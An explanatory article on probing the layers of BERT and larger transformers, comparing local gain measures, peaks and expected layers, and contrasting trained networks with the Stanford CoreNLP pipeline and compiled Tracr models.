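Some of the variation probably comes from turning small gains into shares. For parents and grandparents in Hebrew BERT, no layer is more than about 2 points above layer 0, whereas the largest improvement in English BERT is over 17 points. The Hebrew shares are therefore fractions of a very small total, and clipping adds noise to that total because it counts random rises but not random falls. Suppose that, by chance, a curve rises by 0.4 points four times in its upper layers and falls by the same amount in between. The rises add 1.6 points to the total, which is 8 percent of it if the real gains are 18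 points but 44 percent if they are 2 points. Reports of EMI should therefore give the total gain in points alongside the shares.

Using ten seeds reduces the noise from the probe's random starting weights, but it does not measure how much the results depend on which 1,000 sentences the researchers sampled. The parent and grandparent tasks are also hard for a small probe with this much data. In the Czech, German and Hebrew models, the probe's accuracy on them stayed below 45 percent at every layer.

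### What the first layers contribute

Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the features that help most with these tasks are surprisingly shallow. The largest improvement tends to come as soon as the model has any access to context. That first attention step cannot carry out a long chain of grammatical analysis, but it can easily bring in the neighbouring words, and a preceding "the" is enough to suggest that "watch" is a noun. This fits the evidence from ELMo, where a word's immediate neighbours supplied most of what context added.

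In her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Large Language Models*, Kunz (2024) summarizes the result by saying that the earliest layers add the most information and later layers preserve it. Accuracy is highest in the middle layers because more information has accumulated by then. On the invented curve, accuracy is highest at layer 3, 18 points above layer 0, but 12 of those points were already gained by layer 1.

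A gain at layer 1 does not prove that BERT works out parts of speech there. Kunz also describes a 2020 experiment in which she and Kuhlmann trained a probe to identify a word's neighbours from the word's own vector. With BERT, the probe identified more than half of the immediate neighbours exactly, and it recovered many words further away. A probe that can recover both "the" and "watch" could learn to tag "watch" as a noun from the combination, even if BERT's vector does not encode anything like a noun category. The gain would then show where BERT adds information about neighbouring words to the vector, rather than where it works out the part of speech.

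One way to test this is to make the probe generalize. In a 2021 study, Kunz and Kuhlmann trained part-of-speech probes only on words with their usual tags and tested them on words with unusual ones. They reasoned that a probe that learns the task from scratch should do poorly on unfamiliar cases, while one that reads an existing category from the vector should do better. The probes generalized only to a limited extent. Calculating local gains with this kind of split would show whether the early gains remain when the probe has less opportunity to learn the task itself.

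### Skipped layers and the choice of score

Kunz and Kuhlmann designed their measures on the assumption that information builds up from one layer to the next. Residual connections can break this assumption, because they let information pass through a layer that does not use it. If a property is readable at layer 5, hard to read at layer 6 and readable again at layer 7, layer 7 shows a gain. Conditioning does not prevent this, because the baseline includes only layer 6, not layer 5. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that strong oscillations like this would make all the local measures less meaningful.

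Cumulative scoring is more robust when accuracy oscillates between layers. A cumulative probe at layer 7 can still use layer 5, so it gains only if layer 7 adds something that no lower layer made readable. If the accuracies at layers 0 to 3 are 70, 82, 78 and 82, the cumulative scores could stay at 82 from layer 1 onwards, and layer 3 would show no gain. Researchers who suspect oscillation can compute each layer's gain over the previous layer and its gain over all lower layers together. If the first is large and the second is zero, the layer has probably restored old information.

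Using accuracy as the score may also favour early layers. Accuracy improves when the probe's top answer changes from wrong to right, but not when the probe becomes more certain of a correct answer. Suppose there are only two possible tags, and the probe gives a word's correct tag a probability of 55 percent at layer 1 and 95 percent at layer 4. Accuracy is the same at both layers, but the word's cross-entropy falls from 0.86 bits to 0.07, which counts as a gain between those layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann note that their measures also work with other scores, such as description length, which are less sensitive to the design of the probe.

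### Local measures in larger models

No published study appears to have calculated EMI, or any conditional gain over the previous layer, for a model much larger than BERT-base. The most similar studies use either a different baseline or a different input vector for the probe.

*Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) uses ratios instead of differences, dividing a probe's accuracy at each layer by its accuracy at the layer before. The tasks are true-or-false style classifications, such as recognizing sarcasm or judging film reviews. For the invented curve, the ratios are 1.17, 1.05, 1.02 and 0.97. The study uses these ratios to define a "jumping point", where accuracy rises noticeably, and a "converging point", where it levels off or starts to fall. The ratio gives more weight to gains that start from a low score, so a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts as 1.20 and a rise from 80 to 90 percent as 1.13.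 Because there is no conditioning, a layer that adds some information while making other information harder to read can have a ratio below 1.

*How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) scores the layers of Llama 2 in bits, using $\mathcal{V}$-information with linear probes. The researchers found that accuracy did not adequately show how well different layers distinguish true from counterfactual evidence. Their baseline is a probe with no input, so each score measures how much is readable at a layer rather than how much that layer added. Subtracting the scores of neighbouring layers would give the simple local gain in bits, which, unlike a gain in accuracy, reflects the probe's growing certainty.

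A more direct approach is to probe only what a layer writes. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, studied recent open models, mainly Qwen3. Subtracting the vector that enters a layer from the one that leaves it gives the layer's update:

$$\Delta_i = h^{(i)} - h^{(i-1)}.$$

They trained linear probes on these updates to recognize patterns in short sequences of words. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA. Each probe was trained on sequences from one vocabulary and had to classify sequences from another that shared no words with it, so it could not succeed by memorizing words. The probes did best on updates from the middle layers. In roughly the same layers, the identity of the visible word was harder to read from the updates.

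The BERT results, where the first layers dominated, may differ from this one because the tasks and measures are different. A neighbouring word can reveal a part of speech, while recognizing ABBA requires comparing words at several positions and ignoring what the words are. As for the measures, an update can score highly by repeating information that earlier layers had already made readable, and the probe would not reveal this. Zhang and colleagues report that the outer layers tend to reinforce directions already present in the vector, whereas middle layers write in more independent directions. This makes it more plausible that the middle layers add something new, but a different direction may not contain different information about the pattern.

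Conditional probing could answer the question for these models. Since the update $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the vectors at layers $i$ and $i-1$, a linear probe that receives both layers can make the same predictions as one that receives $\Delta_i$ and layer $i-1$. The conditional gain therefore measures what the update adds beyond what a linear probe could already read from layer $i-1$. Computing it would require two new probes for each layer, one on layers $i$ and $i-1$ and one on layer $i-1$ alone. Both could use the same sequences, again with separate vocabularies for training and testing.

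## How an engineered pipeline gives each task a place

People who describe BERT's layers as a pipeline compare the model to software in which a separate module performs each task and a programmer decides when each module runs. Tenney and colleagues cite Stanford CoreNLP as an example of such a system, the kind that networks like BERT seemed about to replace.

### The modules of Stanford CoreNLP

Researchers at Stanford built the first version of CoreNLP in 2006 to replace the improvised code that connected their separate language tools, and released it as free software in 2010. *The Stanford CoreNLP Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (Manning, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a deliberately simple design. The program creates a record containing only the text, and modules called annotators then work on it one after another. Each module reads the results it needs from the record and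 stores its own there, with a separate name for each kind of result (Stanford NLP, *CoreNLP Pipelines*). Most modules use a new name, so the earlier results remain.

Stanford NLP, the research group that developed the software, uses this example in its documentation: "Stanford University is located in California. It is a great university." The table lists the standard modules in the order they process this text. The requirements are the defaults from a later release, and the last column shows what each module should find if it makes no mistakes.

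| Module | Requires | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | The raw text | 13 tokens, including two full stops |
| Sentence splitter | Tokens | Two sentences |
| Part-of-speech tagger | Tokens, sentences | "Stanford" is a proper noun, "located" a past participle |
| Lemmatizer | Tokens, sentences, tags | The dictionary form of "is" is "be", and that of "located" is "locate" |
| Named-entity recognizer | Tokens, sentences, tags, dictionary forms | "Stanford University" is an organization, "California" a location |
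| Parser | Tokens, sentences, tags | "Stanford University" is the subject of "located" |
| Coreference module | All of the above | "It" refers to "Stanford University" |

The word "located" shows how the lemmatizer depends on the tagger. If the tagger labels it a verb, the lemmatizer returns "locate". If the tagger labels it an adjective, as in "a centrally located hotel", the lemmatizer returns "located". The coreference module, which runs last, has two candidate names for "It". The entity labels rule out neither, since "it" can refer to an organization or a location. The parse is more helpful, because a pronoun in subject position often refers to the previous subject.

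In this system, part-of-speech tagging has a definite place because only the tagger writes the tags. Before it runs, the record contains no tags, and afterwards every module can read them. A probe could still suggest a different place, because a classifier that received only the tokens could guess most of the tags before the tagger had run, as a probe on BERT's layer 0 does. The probe's score measures what a classifier outside the system can work out from the data at that point, rather than which component assigns the tags.

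### Which parts of the order are necessary

Each CoreNLP module declares what it requires and what it provides. The software checks these declarations when someone assembles a pipeline and, as Stanford NLP explains, reports missing modules unless the user turns off the check. It also has a function that adds any prerequisites missing from a list of requested modules.

The requirements only partly determine the order. The parser needs tags but not dictionary forms or entity labels, and the entity recognizer does not need a parse. The parser could therefore run fourth, fifth or sixth, which gives three orders of the seven modules that satisfy every requirement in the table. Entity recognition comes before parsing in the standard order, but the parser would produce the same tree if entity recognition came later. So even in a pipeline, the order of two tasks does not show that the later one depends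 on the earlier one.

Requirements can also change when developers solve a task in a different way. Stanford NLP's *Coreference Resolution* describes three interchangeable modules for English:

| Coreference module | Time for earlier modules (seconds per document) | Time for coreference itself | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.87 | 0.11 | 49.5 |
| Statistical | 0.48 | 1.23 | 56.2 |
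| Neural | 3.22 | 4.96 | 60.0 |

The statistical module needs only the dependency links between words, which a fast parser can supply. The other two modules also need a full constituent tree, which takes longer to compute. Even without that tree, the statistical module does better than the rule-based one, so resolving pronouns does not itself require constituent parsing, although particular methods do.

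Requirements differ between pipelines. In ELRC-SHARE's *Illinois NLP Pipeline*, the entity recognizer depends on no other module, so it could run first. The module that labels the semantic roles of verbs requires entity labels, a constituent parse, part-of-speech tags and dictionary forms. CoreNLP has no module for semantic roles.

Tenney and colleagues expected named entities to come after parsing, but CoreNLP, the system they cite, recognizes entities before it parses. Their expected order is a reasonable summary of how researchers tend to think about these tasks, but no single program determines it. Anyone who compares a network with "the pipeline" should therefore specify which pipeline they mean and which parts of its order are required.

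The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. CoreNLP's entity recognizer combines statistical taggers for names, rules for money and numbers, and a separate system for dates and times. In 2014 the coreference module also found the expressions that might refer to something, but later releases list that task as a separate module. Splitting a module in two adds a step to the pipeline without changing what the system computes.

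### How errors accumulate

A module that receives a wrong answer from an earlier one has no reason to doubt it. Suppose a pipeline has three stages, each of which handles 95 percent of sentences correctly when its input is correct. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that an error at any stage always spoils the final result. The share of sentences with a correct final result is then

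$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.857,$$

or about 86 percent. With seven such stages, it would be about 70 percent.

Both assumptions affect the figure. Errors are rarely independent, because a sentence that the tagger gets wrong is often hard for the parser too. The figure would be 95 percent if all three stages failed on exactly the same sentences and 85 percent if no two stages ever failed on the same sentence, so independence is close to the worst case here.

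The assumption that errors always propagate makes a larger difference. Labeling "located" as an adjective changes its dictionary form, but the coreference module may still connect "It" to "Stanford University". If the second and third stages produced correct output for half of the inputs containing an error, about 92 percent of the final results would be correct.

Accuracy per word can also overstate the quality of what the next module receives. If a tagger labels 97 percent of words correctly and its errors are independent, it tags every word of a 20-word sentence correctly only about 54 percent of the time, because $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$. The parser therefore receives at least one wrong tag in almost half of such sentences.

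### Passing on more than one answer

Much of the damage comes from passing on only the best answer and discarding the alternatives. In 2006, Finkel, Manning and Ng proposed keeping the alternatives. They treated the pipeline as a network of probabilities, in which each stage gives a distribution over possible answers. If $t$ is an intermediate analysis of sentence $s$, such as a parse, the probability of a final answer $y$ is

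$$P(y \mid s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\,P(y \mid t, s).$$

Take an invented case in which a parser gives three analyses of a sentence probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. The next module has to decide whether "Mary" is the agent. It considers this 20 percent likely under the first analysis and 90 percent likely under each of the others. An ordinary pipeline passes on the first analysis alone and concludes that Mary is not the agent. If all three count, the probability that she is the agent is

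$$0.40 \times 0.20 + 0.35 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.90 = 0.62,$$

and the conclusion is reversed.

A real sentence has far too many possible analyses to add up in this way, so Finkel and colleagues used random samples. The first stage picks an answer at random according to its probabilities and passes it on, and each later stage does the same. After many repetitions, the method chooses the most frequent final answer. It improved on the ordinary pipeline in both tasks they tested, semantic role labelling and textual entailment (deciding whether one text implies another), but it has to run the later stages many times for each sentence.

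### How strict the classical pipeline was

This remedy resembles a much older practice. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn consider it naive to suppose that the field ever had one standard, strict pipeline. The first machine translation researchers already distinguished the processing of words, syntax and meaning, but they thought that each stage should decide as little as possible and pass the text's ambiguity on to the next, for efficiency and accuracy. For example, a tagger that could not tell whether "watch" was a noun or a verb would leave both possibilities open for the parser.

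Niu and colleagues date the stricter view to the late 1970s and early 1980s. They attribute it to a movement in language technology that relied heavily on classical logic, and to research in psychology and cognitive science, including Jerry Fodor's 1983 work on the modularity of the mind, which suggested that people process sentences in separate modules. Proponents of the pipeline qualified it almost at once, calling it a convenient abstraction and describing the process as "incremental", "highly flexible" and "even opportunistic".

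A network that keeps several readings open is quite like what the translation researchers had in mind, but unlike CoreNLP. So evidence that BERT delays or revises its decisions counts against the strict version of the pipeline but is compatible with the looser one. The looser version is also harder to test, because it allows the steps in processing a single sentence to happen in many orders.

### Networks with a task assigned to each layer

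Before BERT, several groups built networks and chose which layer would handle each task. The usual method is to attach a classifier to the chosen layer and train the network to improve that classifier's predictions. Unlike probing, this training changes the representation at that layer.

In 2016, Søgaard and Goldberg trained a recurrent network with several layers on part-of-speech tagging and a second task, which was either dividing sentences into short phrases or giving words detailed grammatical categories. The classifier for the second task was always at the top layer. Results on that task were consistently better when the tagging classifier was at the lowest layer than when it was also at the top. With the tagging classifier at the lowest layer, training on tagging adjusted only that layer, so the upper layers could specialize in the second task.

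Hashimoto and colleagues extended the idea to five tasks in 2017. From the lowest layer to the highest, their network learned part-of-speech tagging, short phrases, dependency parsing, how closely two sentences are related in meaning, and textual entailment. Each layer also received the predictions of lower layers, in a form that preserved uncertainty. If $p_j$ is the predicted probability of label $j$ and $v_j$ is a learned vector for that label, the next layer received the weighted average

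$$\sum_j p_j v_j.$$

If a word was 55 percent likely to be a noun and 45 percent likely to be a verb, the network passed on a mixture of the two label vectors. The network was competitive with the best specialized systems of the time, and joint training generally improved results on the tasks.

In 2018, Strubell and colleagues built a transformer that labels semantic roles and includes a syntactic step. They trained one attention head, a component that determines which other words a word draws information from, to attend from each word to the word it depends on in the syntax tree. Classifiers at a lower layer labeled parts of speech, and the top layer produced the role labels. When the system had to find the verbs itself and used standard word vectors, it scored 2.5 F1 points higher than the best earlier system on news text and more than 3.5 points higher on a different kind of text. These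 comparisons do not isolate the benefit of syntax, because the earlier systems also differed in design.

Users could also replace the syntactic head's output with another program's parse without retraining the network. The network therefore has a known point where the rest of the system receives syntactic information and where a person can change it, which is similar to having CoreNLP's named results.

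The designers of all three networks know where they required a task's answer to be readable, but that doesn't tell them where the network computes it. If a classifier at layer 3 has learned dependency parsing, layer 2 may already have computed most of the parse. Higher layers may also obtain the same information in a different way, without using the classifier's version. Søgaard and Goldberg's comparison is the clearest evidence that placement matters, because they moved the classifier for one task and kept the rest of the design the same.

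### Compiled transformers

Researchers can also build a transformer without training it. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2023, translates a short program into a transformer's weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention and feed-forward steps can do. Tracr assigns every operation to a layer, so researchers know exactly where each one takes place.

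One of the standard examples calculates, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x". It takes two steps:

1. The feed-forward step of layer 1 marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it is not.
2. The attention step of layer 2 averages these marks over the current token and all earlier ones.

For the input "a x b x", the marks are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the shares are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

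Such a model can be used to test methods of locating tasks, and its design alone shows how a linear probe would behave in this case. The compiler gives every possible token its own dimension in the embeddings, so a linear probe at layer 0 can tell perfectly whether a token is an "x" by reading the dimension for "x". The probe's accuracy is 100 percent at every layer, so there is no gain at layer 1, where the program computes the mark, and all the layers tie for the peak. Neither the peak nor the gain locates the operation, because a linear probe could already read the operation's result from its input.

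A probe can only roughly guess the share of "x" tokens at layer 1, where a token's vector contains its own identity, position and mark but nothing about the tokens before it. At layer 2 the probe can read the exact value, so the largest gain correctly identifies that layer. If the program had later layers that left the value unchanged, the probe would do equally well at those layers, and the highest score would not identify layer 2. In this example, gains locate the step that brings in information from other tokens but miss the step that only rewrites what a linear probe could already read.

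Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. Each intermediate result has its own dimensions, and the model contains only what the program needs. Lindner and colleagues also compressed some of their models so that different results had to share dimensions, which makes them more like trained networks. Testing a method on a compiled model is informative when the method fails, because the correct answer is known. A method that finds the right layer there may still fail in BERT.

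### CoreNLP and a trained transformer compared

The table compares CoreNLP in its standard configuration with a transformer such as BERT, which learned its division of labour from predicting words.

| | CoreNLP | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Named results and declared requirements | One vector per token, with no declared contents |
| Commitment | Each module normally passes on a single answer | A vector can support several answers at once |
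| Revision | Only if a later module writes to the same named result | Any later layer can change what is readable |
| Parallel work | One module finishes before the next begins | One layer can make progress on several tasks |
| Persistence | Results stay exactly as they were unless something overwrites them | Residual connections carry information forward, but it can become harder to read |

For locating tasks, the biggest difference between CoreNLP and a transformer is whether each step's inputs are declared. CoreNLP's declarations show that the lemmatizer requires part-of-speech tags and that the parser does not require entity labels. Every transformer layer receives the whole vector, and the architecture does not specify which parts of it the layer uses. An ordering of tasks across BERT's layers therefore does not show which results each step depends on, the information that makes CoreNLP's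 order meaningful.

Differences in how a pipeline and a model commit to a label are harder to observe. A CoreNLP module writes a complete label, such as "organization", in one step. Tenney and colleagues suggest that BERT's higher layers may help with fine distinctions between entity types, such as organizations versus geopolitical entities. The model might determine the broad type first and the exact type later. But the probabilities come from the probe, so an uncertain prediction may only mean that the probe cannot extract a type the model has already determined.

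Later steps can revise earlier results without information flowing backwards. During a single pass through BERT, layer 7 cannot alter the output of layer 3, but it can change the vector that later layers receive. This is how a probe can classify "Toronto" as a city at one layer and as a sports team at a higher one. A programmer can get a similar effect in CoreNLP. Manning and colleagues show how to write a small module that looks words up in a list of place names and stores the label "location" under the name that the entity recognizer uses. If this module ran after the recognizer, it would replace some of the recognizer's labels, and entity recognition would then happen at two points in the pipeline.

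Because a transformer can work on several tasks at once, average positions can make the tasks look more sequential than they are. Suppose that cumulative probes for one task gain 10, 5, 3 and 2 points at layers 1 to 4, and those for another gain 5 points at each layer. The tasks' expected layers are 1.85 and 2.5, which places the first task earlier. But the second task has already gained 5 points at layer 1, and the first is still improving at layer 4. In CoreNLP, by contrast, the tagger finishes before the parser starts.

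CoreNLP's tags remain as easy to read after the last module as they were right after the tagger, so a score measured at the end of the pipeline would be the same as one measured in the middle. In BERT, sentence length becomes much harder to read towards the top layers, so the score depends on which layer the researcher measures.

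## Which layer should count as the task's place

In CoreNLP, the tagger creates the part-of-speech tags, and they never become easier to read afterward. Looking for where tags first appear therefore leads to the same module as looking for where they are easiest to read. In BERT, the two searches often lead to different layers. For unusual part-of-speech tags in seven BERT models, accuracy rose most at layer 1 or 2 but peaked, on average, at about layer 6. Both measurements can be correct, so the researcher still has to decide which layer to call the task's place.

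### The case for first appearance

Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a researcher who wants to know whether BERT resembles a pipeline should look for the layer that adds the information. Anyone describing a pipeline would place tagging where the tagger adds the tags, even if later modules carry them along.

CoreNLP has a step at which the tagger writes a tag, but an observer cannot recognize any such step in BERT. A jump in probe accuracy at layer 1 may only mean that layer 1 brought in the neighbouring word. The pipeline comparison is a good reason to look for the layer that adds the information, but it doesn't show that this is the layer with the largest gain in probe accuracy.

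Probe accuracy may also peak at a late layer that only carries the property forward from earlier ones. When residual connections carry a property unchanged through several layers, probes score about equally at all of them, and which layer scores highest is due to chance. This objection is sound when the accuracy curve is flat but weaker when accuracy rises, because carrying a property forward unchanged leaves the score unchanged. If accuracy climbs steadily from 86 percent at layer 3 to 92 percent at layer 9, the layers in between must have done something that helped the probe, even if they only removed interfering information.

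Finally, measuring gains from one layer to the next excludes what the embeddings already contain, which is enough to determine most part-of-speech tags. But conditional probing against layer 0 also excludes this information, and a researcher who uses it can still locate the task at the peak. The argument therefore supports using a baseline, but not specifically the previous layer.

### The case for greatest accessibility

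The most general argument for the peak starts from the data processing inequality, which implies that a layer as a whole cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. Information can therefore "appear" at a layer only in the sense of becoming readable. On this view, people who look for first appearance are already measuring how readable the information is, so they have no reason to stop at an early layer when a later one is easier to read.

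It makes sense to ask which layer turned an implicit property into a readable one, even though later layers add no new information about the input. Similarly, 17 and 23 determine their product, 391, but one can still ask which step of a program multiplied them. The premise that later layers add no information also applies only to whole layers, not to the few token vectors that most linguistic probes read.

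A more specific argument concerns the rest of the network. Later layers can benefit from a property only to the extent that they can read it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, derive a rule for designing probes from this idea: to measure how much a component could extract, build a probe with exactly the same structure. They chose the attention head, which determines how much each word draws on every other word. A head multiplies the words' vectors by two learned matrices, $K$ and $Q$, and gives each pair of words a score:

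$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^{\top} (Q r_j).$$

A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights $w_{ij}$. For the probe, the researchers trained new matrices to put high weights on the links of the sentence's syntax tree. The probability of a tree $a$ is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of the same product over all possible trees:

$$q(a \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'} \prod_{(i,j) \in a'} w_{ij}}.$$

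They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The table shows how much of this the probe could extract from the best layer of multilingual BERT and two variants of BERT.

| Model | Best layer | Extractable information (bits) | Share of the total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90 |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82 |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89 |

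The result depends on copying the component faithfully. When the researchers forced $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, making the probe resemble earlier structural probes, it extracted at most 23 bits.

These peaks are more informative than most because the probe has the same structure as a part of the model that reads the vectors, but they still show only what a head could extract. When the researchers replaced the probe's weights with those of BERT's own trained heads, none of the heads produced anything close to a syntax tree. Several heads may each track some of the links, or the model may make little use of the tree. A peak at layer 7 also does not rule out earlier layers using the tree, since a head in layer 4 might rely on a rougher version from layer 3.

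Early gains may come from shallow cues that settle only the easy cases, as Tenney and colleagues suggest for BERT. Someone who locates a task where it first appears could blame the test examples and remove the easy ones, but it isn't obvious which ones are easy. The unusual tags in Kunz and Kuhlmann's study seem hard, yet the largest gain for these tags came earlier than for the usual ones. A stricter test would also remove the cases that a classifier can solve from the neighbouring words alone.

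Supporters of the peak can also point to noise, since a gain combines the errors of two scores. If each score has a standard error $s$ and their errors have a correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is

$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

At 90 percent accuracy on 1,000 independent test words, the standard error $s$ of one score is 0.95 points. The difference between two such scores would have a standard error of 1.34 points if their errors were independent, but only 0.60 if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. Probes tested on the same words often make the same mistakes, so a gain can be less noisy than the scores used to calculate it. Choosing a peak also requires comparing scores. On a flat curve, a difference of 0.2 points may decide the peak, whereas the largest gain for unusual tags in English BERT is about 10 points and much easier to identify.

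Another source of error remains even with a larger test set. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues estimated, in bits, how much BERT's vectors add to a context-free baseline. Their estimate equals the true gain, plus the probe's shortfall on the baseline, minus its shortfall on BERT, where a shortfall is the number of extra bits the probe needs compared with a perfect one. If the true gain is 0.05 bits and the shortfalls are 0.03 and 0.10, the estimate is −0.02, although the true gain cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues had no remedy for this error.

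The simplest argument for the peak is that it is clearly the right choice for someone who feeds a layer's vectors into another system. But this gives no reason to think the model itself performs the task there.

### Three readings of "first appears"

Researchers who agree to look for the layer where a task first appears can still choose the first layer where the score reaches a threshold, the layer with the largest gain in score, or the expected layer from cumulative scoring. Each measure gives a different answer in the following invented example. For simplicity, the example assumes that a probe on any single layer scores the same as a probe that also sees all the lower layers.

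| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 63 | 70 | 74 | 76 | 87 | 90 |
| Gain (points) | – | 13 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 3 |

The largest gain is at layer 1. The expected layer is

$$\frac{1 \times 13 + 2 \times 7 + 3 \times 4 + 4 \times 2 + 5 \times 11 + 6 \times 3}{40} = 3.$$

With a threshold of 80 percent, the task first appears at layer 5, and the peak is at layer 6.

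A threshold is easy to explain but arbitrary. Lowering it from 80 to 70 percent would move the task to layer 2. A fixed threshold also treats tasks unequally, since part-of-speech tagging already exceeds 80 percent at layer 0 of BERT. Defining the threshold as a share of the total improvement solves this problem, though the researcher still has to choose the share. In the example, half of the improvement is complete by layer 2 and 90 percent by layer 5.

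The layer with the largest gain can change abruptly. If 3 of the 13 points gained at layer 1 came at layer 5 instead, the largest gain would move from layer 1 to layer 5, while the expected layer would rise only from 3.0 to 3.3. But the expected layer can be one where little of the gain occurs. Here it is layer 3, which contributes only 4 of the 40 points.

The pipeline argument gives no reason to prefer any of the three measures. If one layer did the whole task, accuracy would rise in a single step, and all three measures would give that layer, provided the step crossed the threshold. They disagree widely here, so the task probably has no single place.

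### Does a task have one place?

The peak and the three measures of first appearance each reduce a whole curve to one number, even when the work is spread over many layers. Claims about the order of tasks rest on such numbers, and these claims are still common. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that large language models reproduce the classical pipeline, in which semantic processing follows syntactic analysis. Its geometric measurements partly confirm this. Such an order can hold on average even if both kinds of processing extend over much of the network.

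The next table gives invented scores for four ways a six-layer model might process a task. In the first three rows, cumulative probes again score the same as single-layer ones.

| Pattern | Accuracy at layers 0 to 6 (%) | Peak | First layer at 80% | Largest gain | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 50, 50, 50, 90, 90, 90, 90 | Tie, 3 to 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradual | 50, 56, 62, 68, 74, 80, 86 | 6 | 5 | Tie, 1 to 6 | 3.5 |
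| Two routes | 50, 50, 70, 70, 70, 90, 90 | Tie, 5 and 6 | 5 | Tie, 2 and 5 | 3.5 |
| Lost and rebuilt | 90, 75, 60, 60, 60, 75, 85 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Undefined |

Tenney and colleagues found that probes for semantic relations in BERT-large kept improving through nearly all the layers, which resembles the gradual pattern. For such a task, the peak is at the last layer even though every layer contributed to the result, and which layer has the largest gain depends on noise. It is more accurate to give the range of layers in which the improvement goes from 10 to 90 percent complete, which is layers 1 to 6 for the gradual pattern.

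The two-route pattern could arise if the model solved half of the examples at layer 2, from a neighbouring word, and the other half at layer 5, from the rest of the sentence. The expected layer is the same as in the gradual pattern and falls between two layers where accuracy does not change. To tell the patterns apart, a researcher can group the examples by the layer at which a cumulative probe first classifies them correctly, and check whether the groups differ recognizably, for example in the distance between the relevant words.

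Components can also work in parallel within a layer. If several attention heads each handle some of the links in a syntax tree, a layer number can be correct without identifying the heads responsible. Two routes may also compute the same property for the same words. If layer 2 has already made the property fully readable, a second computation at layer 5 adds nothing a probe could detect, so all the measures would miss it. The second computation might still keep the model working if something damaged the result from layer 2.

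In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) found evidence that models can lose and rebuild information about a word's identity. They trained the same transformer design on three objectives: translation, predicting the next word, and recovering hidden words as BERT does. For each model, they collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped the vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters. They then estimated the mutual information between a token's cluster and its identity.

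This information fell from layer to layer in the next-word model, and more gradually in the translation model. In the model trained like BERT, it fell at first but recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues infer that the vectors regained the information from other tokens, since a layer as a whole could not gain any. But the clusters capture only part of what a vector contains, so some of the recovery may mean that identity became more prominent in vectors that already encoded it.

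They also examined positions where a random token had replaced the original. At these positions, deeper layers held less information about the visible token and more about the original, which the model had to infer from the context.

When the input word is intact, either layer 0 or the top layers could count as the place of word identity. The input supplies the word, and the model later makes it readable again to predict it. The peak locates the first of these events, and the largest gain locates the second. Cumulative scoring locates neither, because a probe that can always use layer 0 never improves as layers are added, so the expected layer is zero divided by zero. A U-shaped curve therefore needs two locations, one for the loss and one for the recovery.

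### Matching the measure to the purpose

| Purpose | Most suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining how the model computes a property | The conditional gain at every layer, checked against all lower layers | Shallow cues can produce large early gains |
| Extracting features for another system | The peak on validation data | The best point may not be a layer's final output |
| Choosing where to intervene | The range of layers where the component that reads the property could extract it | The component may not use what it could extract |
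| Comparing models | The expected layer or the share of early gains, as a fraction of depth | The test examples must be comparable |

To explain a computation, researchers need the gains at all layers, since the largest may account for only a third of the total, as in the example above. Checking each gain against all lower layers excludes those that only restore earlier information. Calculating the gains separately for examples that need only neighbouring words and for those that need more context also helps. These steps produce a short list of candidate layers to test by intervention.

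For feature extraction, the peak is the right target, but an exhaustive search for it takes a lot of compute. Odonnat and colleagues ran such a search and found that the best depth was around 70 percent in the Qwen3 models and close to 50 percent in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Their alternative, which takes less compute, was to use the second normalization step at 60 percent depth. This beat the last layer's output by an average of 2.4 points and did better in 78 percent of the 216 combinations of model and task. The layer's final output at the same depth was less reliable, and using it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points in the smallest Llama model.

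They chose this fixed location after seeing the results on the same benchmark, so it may work less well elsewhere, but it is a sensible starting point for a small search on validation data. The advice also applies only to models with frozen weights. In an experiment with an image model, accuracy was highest in intermediate layers when the new images differed greatly from the training data. After the model was fine-tuned on the new images, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers.

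An intervention has to come after the model has put the property into a usable form and before the components that use it have read it. A later layer may recompute the property from the context if the intervention comes too early, and no remaining component will respond if it comes too late. For example, if a property becomes readable at layer 3 and is most readable at layer 9, but only attention heads in layers 4 and 5 use it, changing it at layer 9 has no effect. A probe built like the component that reads the property can narrow the search, and researchers can then choose among the remaining layers by measuring how much intervening at each one changes the output.

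Comparisons between models of different sizes should use relative depth, which stayed roughly constant for each task between BERT-base and BERT-large. The layer with the largest gain is a poor basis for comparison because it lies near the bottom of almost every BERT model. The expected layer and the share of early gains use more of the curve, but they should be reported with the total improvement.

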